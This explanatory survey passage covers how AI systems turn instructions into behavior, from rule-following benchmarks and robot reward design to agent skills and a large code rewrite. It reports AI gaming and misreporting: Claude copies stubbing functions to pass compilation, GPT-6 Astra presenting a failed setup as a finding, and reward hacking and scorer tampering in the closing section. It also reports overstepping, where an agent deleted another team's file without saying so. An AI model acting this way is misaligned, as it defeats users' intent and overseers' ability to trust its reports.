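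Tests from 2026 more often compare the same model with and without the rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Its score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people who also had to discover the rules, and a score of 100 roughly matches those people. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tests models on short games with unfamiliar controls. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses a survival game, based on a relative of Crafter, in which several agents must cooperate. The scores below are comparable only within a row.

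| Test | Model | Without rules or guide | With rules or guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| Ning and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| *Gym-Anything-RT* | Luna | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* | Gemma 4 31B | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, solved every level in the test once it had the rules, so its main difficulty had been discovering them. The much smaller Qwen model gained almost nothing from the rules. It could read them but could not plan a path that satisfied them, which suggests that the rules were operational only for Opus 5.

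When the researchers added rules and cues for working together in the survival game, Gemma's coordination score rose from 0.7 to 8.8 percent, but its score for ordinary progress fell from 10.1 to 7.3 percent, nearly back to its level without the guide.

A model's existing habits can also interfere with following written instructions. *ICLWorld* (2026) gives agents tasks with a written rule. Without the rule, the agents succeeded in only a few runs, when a plausible guess happened to match it. With the rule, they did far better on some versions than others. In the number puzzle 2048, agents were much more successful when the rule was to maximize the score, a usual aim of the game, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner.

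### Rewards for checkable instructions

Developers also use rewards to train language models to follow instructions more exactly, but these rewards mostly don't teach the models what the words mean. *VerIF* (2025) reports that when two models had 64 attempts at each instruction in a standard test, the share of instructions they followed at least once was over 20 percent higher than with a single attempt. The models could already produce correct answers, and training with rewards can make them do so more often.

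Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. The model writes several answers to each request. The program checks each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum over the constraints the answer satisfies. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

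Many models already did well on IFEval, a popular test with 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for a new test, IFBench, to find out whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only those 25. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50 percent. The researchers then trained a model with eight billion weights on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench.

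| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The score on unfamiliar constraints rose by 19 points, so the model had learned something general, but it still failed more than half of them. Training on a wider variety of constraints helped, as did combining as many as five or six in one request. The range of numbers mattered too. In one experiment, models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did worse than models whose training had included the numbers in the test.

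The drawback appears in the last column, which measures the quality of answers to general requests. In one example, a user asks a math question about the best price for flowers and adds several constraints, including words the answer must contain. The trained model prints the required words over and over in bold type and never answers the question. The reward program checked only the constraints, so solving the problem would not have increased the model's reward.

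To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates how good the answer is overall. An answer that satisfies constraints gains 1 point if its rating is high and loses 0.5 otherwise. An answer that satisfies none gets no adjustment. This restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the improvement on IFBench, although the two training runs also differed in other settings.

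The new reward still ranks the constraint above the task. One of the paper's examples is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. If satisfying the constraint is worth 1 point, a good recipe that does so earns 2, and a list of unrelated words earns 0.5. A good recipe that uses "sugar" twice earns nothing, though most people who wanted to make tiramisu would prefer it to the list.

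## Language models that write policies and reward functions

In each of these experiments, researchers had to decide what to reward and write a program to calculate it. A language model can do some of that work. Given a request in English, it can write a reward function for a learner to maximize, write the program that controls a robot, or choose from a list of things the robot can already do. Researchers tried all three approaches in 2022 and 2023, starting with choosing from a list.

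### Choosing from a list of skills

If someone tells a kitchen robot "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model may suggest trying a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the robot cannot vacuum. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that restricted the model to skills the robot had already learned. SayCan controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

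Each skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge", a controller that carries it out, and an estimate of how likely the controller is to succeed in the current situation. The estimate is a Q-value, which is the total reward a learner expects. This equals the probability of success if the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and later rewards get full weight.

The language model supplies a second number. It reads the request and the steps taken so far, then calculates how probable each skill's description is as the next step. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

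score = p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | situation, skill)

Suppose the robot hears about the spill while facing a counter that has an apple on it but no sponge. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Sounds useful | Likely to succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
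| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The language model alone would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, whereas SayCan looks for one first. It then adds "find a sponge" to the steps taken and recalculates the scores. With the sponge in view, picking it up might have a 0.85 chance of success, so that skill would probably have the highest score. The process repeats until the model selects "done".

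The real system responded to this request by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person. It could not wipe up the spill because it had no skill for wiping, so the person probably got less help than they wanted.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with three people judging each attempt. In a replica kitchen, where the robot had trained, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84 percent of the time and carried out the request 74 percent of the time. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent.

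Without the success estimates, only 67 percent of the plans were correct. The share of correct plans fell most, from 64 to 18 percent, for requests that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. For planning as a whole, the estimates halved the errors, from 33 to 16 percent, which is a more accurate description than the researchers' claim that they nearly doubled performance.

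The language model caused 65 percent of the remaining errors, and the success estimates caused the rest. The model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as EMMA did, so "bring me a snack that isn't an apple" could fail. Having it write a short explanation before choosing helped with such requests.

Choosing the right skills is also of limited use if the robot performs them poorly. With added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only a third of them. A list of skills also leaves little room for advice about how to do something, such as "Be careful near the edge," which is not a step the robot can select.

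### Writing the control program

A program can express that kind of advice because it can include conditions and loops. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google had a language model write robot control programs in Python. The prompt contains several example commands, written as comments, each followed by code that carries it out. The model then writes code for a new command. This code calls functions that report what the robot's cameras detect and functions that move the robot.

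For example, a model might write this:

```
# carry the cup to the shelf, and be careful near the edge
while not at("shelf"):
    near_edge = distance_to_edge("cup") < 0.15
    move_toward("shelf", speed=0.1 if near_edge else 0.4)
```

The robot slows from 0.4 to 0.1 meters per second whenever the cup is within 15 centimeters of the edge. If nobody has written the function distance_to_edge, the system prompts the model to write it, and then any undefined functions inside it. This lets the model build a complicated program out of short pieces. The technique helped it solve 39.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. That was a record in 2022, but current models solve nearly all of the problems.

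The code gives "careful" and "near" exact meanings that the advisor never stated. Moving slowly is a reasonable interpretation of being careful, but so is gripping the cup more firmly or taking another route. Anyone who reads Python can find the 0.15 and change it.

Errors in perception are harder to find. If the vision system misidentifies a shadow as the edge of the table, the program runs normally but the robot slows down in the wrong place. The model also cannot write a working test for something the robot cannot detect, such as whether the cup is too hot. Liang and colleagues assumed that every command was feasible, so their system could not reliably recognize an infeasible one.

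According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, the main difficulty is still connecting code to the physical world. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and the shape of its body.

Later systems mostly add ways to check or constrain the code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several, including Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behavior trees, a standard structure for robot control, and revises them using feedback while they run. Another project uses language models to predict what robot code will do, which takes fewer resources than running it on a robot. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* report (2025), a model specialized for robotics controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. It succeeded in about half of its attempts, compared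 with about a quarter for a general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Writing the reward

Some movements are hard to program step by step. Few people could write down how each joint of a four-legged robot should move to make it stand on its hind legs, but the result is fairly easy to describe: the body should be upright and the front feet off the ground. A reward function can score how well the robot matches this description, and an optimizer can then search for movements that score highly.

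Wenhao Yu and colleagues at Google took this approach in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023). One language model turns the user's request into a more detailed description of the motion, and another turns that description into code that sets targets, such as the body's height and tilt. A controller then repeatedly simulates possible movements a short way ahead and carries out the beginning of the best one. The controller needs no training for a new request, so the user can watch the result and ask for a change.

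The researchers tested the system on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated hand. It reliably completed 90 percent of them, while a version that wrote code using ready-made skills, as in *Code as Policies*, completed 50 percent. A better set of skills would presumably have narrowed the gap. The system that wrote rewards was also limited, since the model could only set targets for quantities the researchers had made available.

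*Text2Reward* (2023) removed much of that restriction by letting the model write the reward as an ordinary program, which a reinforcement learner then used for training. The programs give dense rewards, meaning that the robot receives credit for partial progress. For opening a drawer, a simple dense reward might be:

r = −(distance from hand to handle) + 2 × (distance the drawer has opened)

With distances in meters, the robot earns −0.5 when its hand is half a meter from a closed drawer. It earns 0 when it touches the handle, and 0.6 when it has pulled the drawer out by 0.3 meters and is still holding the handle. If the robot were rewarded only for fully opening the drawer, it might move at random for a very long time before earning anything.

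On 13 of 17 object-handling tasks, robots trained with these model-written rewards did about as well as or better than robots trained with expert-written ones, and learned about as quickly. The model could also revise a reward after a person watched the robot and said what it was doing wrong.

### Eureka's search for better rewards

A reward can look sensible and still teach the wrong behavior. With the drawer reward above, a robot might learn to touch the handle and stop, because reaching it is easy and pulling is hard. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues built *Eureka* (2023) to find and correct such problems by testing the rewards. It works as follows:

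1. A person supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a fitness function, F, which measures success. For the drawer, F might be the share of attempts that end with it open.
2. GPT-4 writes a batch of different reward functions, usually 16.
3. For each one that runs, a reinforcement learner trains a robot in simulation.
4. F scores the trained robots, and the system picks the best reward in the batch.
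5. The system gives GPT-4 that reward's code, together with statistics from training. These include F and the separate value of each part of the reward at several points.
6. GPT-4 writes a new batch based on this information. After about five rounds, Eureka returns the reward with the highest score so far.

Writing many reward functions at once makes it likely that at least one will run. If each had a 30 percent chance of running, the chance that all 16 would fail would be 0.7^16, or about 0.3 percent.

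The statistics provide more information than a final score. Suppose the distance part of the drawer reward rises from −0.5 to 0 early in training, while the opening part stays at 0 and F never rises. The robot has evidently learned to reach the handle but not to pull it. GPT-4 might then increase the weight on opening from 2 to 20, or add a reward for gripping the handle. An F of 0 alone would not show whether the robot had even found the drawer.

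Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones on 29 tasks involving ten types of robot. Eureka's rewards produced better results on 83 percent of the tasks, and the average improvement, measured on a common scale, was 52 percent. The reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, so the standard was high. In a separate demonstration, Eureka trained a simulated hand to spin a pen by first teaching it to turn the pen to chosen positions.

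Eureka had one advantage in this comparison, because it could train robots with up to 80 rewards in a search and keep the one that scored highest on F. The experts presumably tried several versions too, but not necessarily to maximize F. The result shows that an automated search can produce excellent rewards. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands reward design better than an expert, since its first attempt often did much worse.

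Eureka also needs F, which already expresses much of what the person wants. Someone who can write a test for an open drawer has already made the goal measurable, and Eureka has to find a reward that makes it learnable. For a goal such as "run in a natural way", there may be no obvious test. In one experiment, the researchers replaced F with a person's written comments on a simulated humanoid's running. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting gait to the one from the original Eureka, even though it was slower.

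A robot trained in simulation can also earn a high reward by moving in ways that would damage a real machine. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, prompts the language model to include safety in the reward. It also has the model choose how much to vary conditions such as friction during training, so that the robot can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. A robot dog trained this way walked on a yoga ball.

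*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) adds a model that gives feedback based on visual observations of the robot. On four tasks from the collection used in *Text2Reward*, the method's average success rate was about 94 percent, higher than that of expert-written rewards. Visual feedback can replace some of the person's comments, but the result then depends on whether the model recognizes the behavior the person wanted.

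### From language directly to motion

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The model learns from recordings of people operating robots, usually after training on text and images from the web. Nobody writes a list of skills or a reward for each request.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) used a simple method to connect the model to a robot's movements. It divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves to the left, into 256 levels, and the model output a string of level numbers as it would output words. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for RT-1, an earlier model without the same training on web data.

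Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 (2025) on robots in homes that were not in its training data. Given a broad request such as cleaning a kitchen, the model first writes a short instruction, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements to carry it out. It therefore does both of the jobs that SayCan divided between a language model and a set of controllers. After training in about 100 places, it performed nearly as well in new ones as a version that had trained in the test locations.

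Success on a task does not prove that a robot is following the instruction. Several of these models score above 95 percent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the camera angle or the robot's starting position, and scores fell below 30 percent. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. They had probably learned which task went with which scene, much as some programs in the previous section earned rewards without reading the manual.

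With the older methods, a person who suspects this problem can check SayCan's scores for the skills it considered or read how a generated program defines "near". A vision-language-action model leaves no such record, so the person usually has to try the instruction and watch what happens, as with the models trained on written principles.

### Procedures that software agents load when needed

For software agents, much of the advice remains in plain text. An agent such as Claude Code reads standing instructions at the start of each session, and a user can also write procedures for particular kinds of work. Anthropic introduced a format for these procedures, called Agent Skills, in October 2025. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which explains how to do something. Some skills also include programs or reference documents.

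At first, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. When a request seems to match, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. A user can therefore have hundreds of procedures without exceeding the limit on how much text the model can read at once. But the description now has to specify when the skill applies, as a rule's conditions do. If the description mentions "quarterly reports" and the user asks for "the numbers for Thursday's meeting", the agent may never open the right file.

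Some agents also write their own skills. A June 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations*, describes one called Hermes Agent. After working on a problem for a long time or fixing an error, it can save the procedure as a new skill if it judges that it succeeded. A background program archives skills unused for more than 90 days.

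Like PRODIGY's test for rules, this test disfavors advice about rare events, so Hermes may archive a good but rarely used procedure for restoring a damaged database. It can also keep a bad skill that it uses often.

The best evidence that skills help comes from *SkillsBench* (2026), which gave agents 86 tasks in 11 fields and used a program to check each answer. Skills that people had selected and edited raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know a lot about programming. The skills made results worse on 16 tasks. Skills the agents wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average, although Hermes may do better because it waits until it has solved a problem before writing a skill.

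Instruction files that apply to a whole project have a weaker record. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, tested coding agents with and without such files. The files tended to lower success rates and raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20 percent. Model-generated files did worse than those written by developers.

The agents generally obeyed the files, but they ran more tests and read more of the project than the task required. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that developers should include only essential ones. Bhandari and Duncan's participants had a similar problem when extra rules for one part of a task led them to neglect others.

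The two results are compatible because a skill in *SkillsBench* contained knowledge relevant to its task, while a project file applies to every task, even when most of its contents are irrelevant. Neither study supports adding instructions just in case they help.

### Rewriting Bun

Written procedures work best when the agent can also tell whether it has succeeded. In a large example from May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, the widely used program he created for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust prevents many kinds of memory error that had been crashing Bun.

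In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he did more than give Claude the instruction "rewrite Bun in Rust". He already had a test suite that could run on either version, because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. On one type of computer, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The new version was supposed to behave like the old one, so he could use the tests to settle most questions about whether a piece of code was right.

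Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig, and had it turn the discussion into a guide. Claude prepared a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Before translating all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner tried the process on three. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections.

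The first check was whether the code would compile into a program the computer could run. Told to get everything to compile, some copies of Claude replaced difficult functions with stubs, empty placeholders that let the code compile without doing its job. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

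Claude then worked through the failing tests. About 64 copies worked at once during the busiest periods, and eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, and no one had skipped or deleted any. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

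Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success. But the result is easy to confirm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

The rewrite passed all the tests but still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then stopped working. One came from two commands that look almost the same in Zig and Rust. The Zig command always runs the instruction inside it, but the Rust command leaves that instruction out of the version users receive. As a result, a feature for updating web pages during development worked in the programmers' version but sometimes broke in the public one.

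In another case, Claude had put in a temporary value of 64 where the old program used 2,048, and never replaced it. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit. None of the tests had required more names than the new limit allowed. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also corrects 128 bugs from the old one.

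Most projects do not start with such good tests. Bun's team had built theirs over several years, and the old program showed how the new one should behave in almost every case, so the four-word goal was already nearly operational when Claude received it.

### When a person has to judge the result

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work for which no such check existed. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks based on their own jobs, including designing graphics and writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results against lists of what they would expect from an employee. Meeting every item would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

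The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The items the models missed may also have been the hardest, so the models may have done less than 65 percent of the work.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The examples showed the standard to meet, but the model had to work out which features mattered.

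In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A simple automatic check would probably have passed the experiment because it ran and produced data, so someone had to ask whether the finding made sense.

Newer models had improved by November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

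Models can sometimes meet a human standard. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. But the six models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder to replace the human judge. Sumner could use copies of Claude as reviewers because whether something is a memory error doesn't depend on the reviewer's preferences, and the tests could catch some of what the reviewers missed. There is no comparable test to correct a model that prefers its own cluttered chart.

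## Literal and intended readings of vague advice

The literal reading of advice is what its words mean, and the intended reading is what the advisor wanted done. Epoch's request for a chart came with examples but no test for whether a chart was good, and a learner given a request like this has to work out what the person probably wanted. FOO and BAR started from the words of the advice and the rules of Hearts, and had no information about the advisor.

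Jones made assumptions about the advisor part of the method. His program Brainstormer plans responses to terrorist attacks and takes its advice in the form of proverbs. A proverb leaves out every detail of the problem at hand, so the program has to supply them. (It receives the proverbs in a formal notation, not in English.)

### Proverbs for a planner

In Jones's example, members of the Palestine Liberation Organization have taken five Americans hostage and killed one. The program's goals are to prevent similar crises and to act against the people responsible. It first plans on its own until it can get no further. Whenever a memory search fails, it records a query and a procedure for using any answer that turns up. One query is for a plan to prevent future hostage-taking. Another is for an explanation of the crisis, because the program has a general rule for preventing a bad event by removing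 its cause.

The user then offers the proverb "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful". Brainstormer handles it as follows:

1. It translates the proverb into the planner's terms. The proverb becomes an explanation, in which someone does something illegal because they are suffering.
2. It looks for a query that this could answer. The explanation fits the hostage-taking, the killing and the crisis as a whole. The program chooses the crisis, which includes the other two.
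3. It looks for support. The advice now amounts to two claims: the terrorists were suffering, and their suffering led them to cause the crisis. A memory search finds a stock explanation for the first claim, which is poor living conditions in refugee camps.
4. Only the second claim still lacks support, so the program assumes that the user meant to assert it.

The planner then resumes where it had been stuck and suggests building public housing for the refugees.

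In the fourth step, the program accepts a claim about causes without evidence because it assumes a helpful advisor must have meant to tell it something. People often treat advice this way, but the program would accept a false claim just as readily. It could also misjudge the user's point. The same proverb could be a warning about the second goal, since harsh retaliation would cause more suffering and perhaps more attacks.

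In that example, what Jones calls the "literal" interpretation already matched a query and only needed more detail. A second proverb, "an old poacher makes the best keeper", matches no query. Brainstormer interprets it as a way to improve a plan of defense by giving the job to someone who resembles the attackers, but it has not considered any plan of defense. It infers that the user is trying to help, and that this advice would help only if a defense were worth planning. It checks that a defense could deter attacks, adopts the idea and suggests hiring a former terrorist. To derive this interpretation, the program needs information about how its own planner works, including when the planner can use such a suggestion.

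Jones describes these two cases but does not describe a test of how often the program's interpretation matches what a user meant. The first output lists the assumption about refugee camps next to the plan, so a user who meant something else could see where the program misinterpreted the advice.

### Advice without distances or timing

Ordinary advice is less cryptic than a proverb, but it also leaves out a lot. A person teaching someone to play a Mario video game might say "Jump on the enemy" without adding that Mario should be within 2.5 blocks of the enemy and that the player should hold the jump key for 10 frames. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue that learning agents should accept advice without such details.

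One method links a type of object to an action and at first applies the advice wherever that object appears. The learner follows the advice a set number of times, then relies on Q-values from its own experience. In a Mario game, one learner was advised to jump right on meeting a Goomba, a common enemy. It found that this worked when the Goomba was a moderate distance to Mario's right, and worked badly when the Goomba was above him.

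After 400 trials, agents given the best advice from participants fell into chasms about 16 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for agents without advice. Agents given deliberately bad advice also fell 34 percent of the time, so they had recovered from it. Adding warnings, such as not to walk into enemies, roughly doubled the reward agents earned from different objects.

This learner gets the missing distances and timing from the reward, so it doesn't need to reason about the advisor. That works as long as the reward encourages the behavior the advisor wants. If a player wanted Mario to leave the Goombas unharmed, the learner couldn't tell from the score. The person who wrote the reward may also have left things out.

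### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than the definition of it. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward with a map of grass and dirt in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight through it if it follows her reward literally.

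Inverse reward design works out which true goals would have led Alice to write this reward for the map she had in mind. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward, training map) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the true reward the robot would earn on the training map by following the stated reward. The number β measures how skilled the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

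Suppose the training map has a short route over grass and a longer one on dirt. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 8 to her and the grass route 6. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is still worth 8, but the grass route is worth 9. The robot takes the dirt route if she penalizes grass and the grass route if she doesn't. With β at 1, Alice would include the penalty with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88, if she dislikes grass. If she doesn't mind it, she would include the penalty by mistake with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁹), or 0.27. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing the penalty raises the probability that she dislikes grass from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

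The calculation for lava is different because the training map had none. A penalty for lava would have had no effect there, so Alice was equally likely to write this reward whether or not she minded lava. If the robot began with a probability of 0.5 that lava is harmful, it should still have 0.5. A literal reading would instead take the missing penalty to mean that the robot may cross lava.

The robot then compares each route's lowest value across the plausible rewards and chooses the route where that value is highest. If a shortcut across lava is worth 9 when lava is harmless and −50 when it isn't, and a detour is worth 8 either way, the robot takes the detour, whereas a literal robot takes the shortcut to gain one point.

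Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. Robots using it entered lava in fewer runs than literal ones, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no way to label lava. They did less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because her true goal was harder to infer from terrain that had already been sorted.

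The same caution would make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so the researchers expected that robots would eventually have to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also requires knowing which situations the designer had in mind. Alice's robot has her training map, but a spoken sentence usually comes with no such record. An advisor who says "avoid taking points" without mentioning shooting the moon is probably thinking of ordinary hands. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a later method that lets a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as evidence about a single goal.

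### Instructions as a speaker's choice

People use similar reasoning to understand each other. If someone says "I ate some of the cookies", listeners conclude that some are left, because a speaker who had eaten them all could easily have said so. The sentence would still be literally true if none were left.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, applied this to advice. In their model, a guide who knows which mushrooms are good advises a tourist who is about to visit one or more patches. The guide can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that spots are worth +1. The guide chooses whichever is more useful:

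usefulness = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

H is the number of patches the tourist will visit. The present reward is what the tourist can expect at the patch in view, and the future reward is the average at patches the guide cannot see.

Suppose the instruction is worth 2 at this patch but only 0.5 at later ones, where that mushroom may not grow, while the description is worth 1.5 at this patch and 1 at later ones. The instruction is better for a single visit, but over four visits the description averages 1.125 per visit and the instruction only 0.875.

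A listener can use this in reverse, because the form of the advice helps to show when it applies even if the guide doesn't say. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about this patch, so the listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere. A description suggests a general rule.

To test the model, the researchers had 99 people each advise 28 tourists. Nearly all the advisers used both instructions and descriptions, preferring instructions for a single visit and descriptions for longer trips. The researchers then calculated how well different listeners would do at future patches. A literal listener would earn 0.79 per choice. A listener that inferred both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was thinking would earn 0.94, and listeners that assumed a fixed number of visits fell in between. The best possible average was 1.75, so even a good interpretation of one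 remark missed much of what the guide knew.

People were also more honest than the model predicted. Sometimes a guide could lead the tourist to better choices by exaggerating, for example by saying spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1. Participants regularly gave the true value instead.

Participants chose from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions with fixed meanings, so it was possible to work out what else a guide could have said. Someone who types a request to a software agent has too many alternatives for the agent to compare them all this way.

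### What prompts leave unsaid

Language models draw such conclusions without an explicit calculation. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they succeed. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel assistant, for example, might need to warn about the weather or mention visas. Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

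Omitting a requirement made models 22.6 percent less likely to meet it, on average. But in 41.1 percent of cases, they still met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They were best at guessing requirements about format, at 70.7 percent, and much worse at conditional ones, at 22.9 percent. For example, a warning about monsoon season matters only for some trips, and the model has to recognize which ones. FOO had the same condition gap, with far less general knowledge.

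Developers were not good at judging which requirements they needed to state. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements from existing prompts, the models still met 65.2 percent of them.

Stating every requirement was not a good solution either. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B. An automated search that chose which requirements to state improved the smaller model's results by 3.8 percent and made its prompts more than 40 percent shorter. Leaving out what the model would do anyway can help, but a method that mostly reordered and merged the requirements helped more, improving the results by 5.8 percent.

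These models are now old, and newer ones probably guess better. Human annotators chose the requirements largely from a language model's suggestions, so the study measured agreement with common preferences rather than with what any particular user wanted.

### Different readings of the same principles

AI companies' written principles cover an enormous range of situations, so their wording leaves a lot to interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find weak points in these principles. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another. For example, honesty and kindness may conflict when someone asks for an opinion of their bad poem. The researchers then compared the responses of 12 leading models.

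Where the models disagreed strongly, they broke the written principles 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The researchers traced this to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. A company can thus use disagreement between models to find passages to rewrite.

Disagreement among the 12 models doesn't show which reading the company intended. The models came from different families and had different training, so some may have understood a principle the same way but given it different weight. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct either, since all the models could share the same mistake.

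### Satisfying the words

An agent can also follow the literal reading when the intended one is fairly obvious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents engage in this and similar behavior. For 20 models, it reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated across 25 scenarios.

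*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports very large differences in how often models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate. In one scenario, the user asked for more free space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This did free up space, but hardly anyone who asked for that would have wanted this file deleted.

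The test also counts tampering with the program that scores the work, so not every case is a misreading. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how ambiguous each request was. All the models were tested on the same scenarios, so vague wording alone cannot explain why their rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent.

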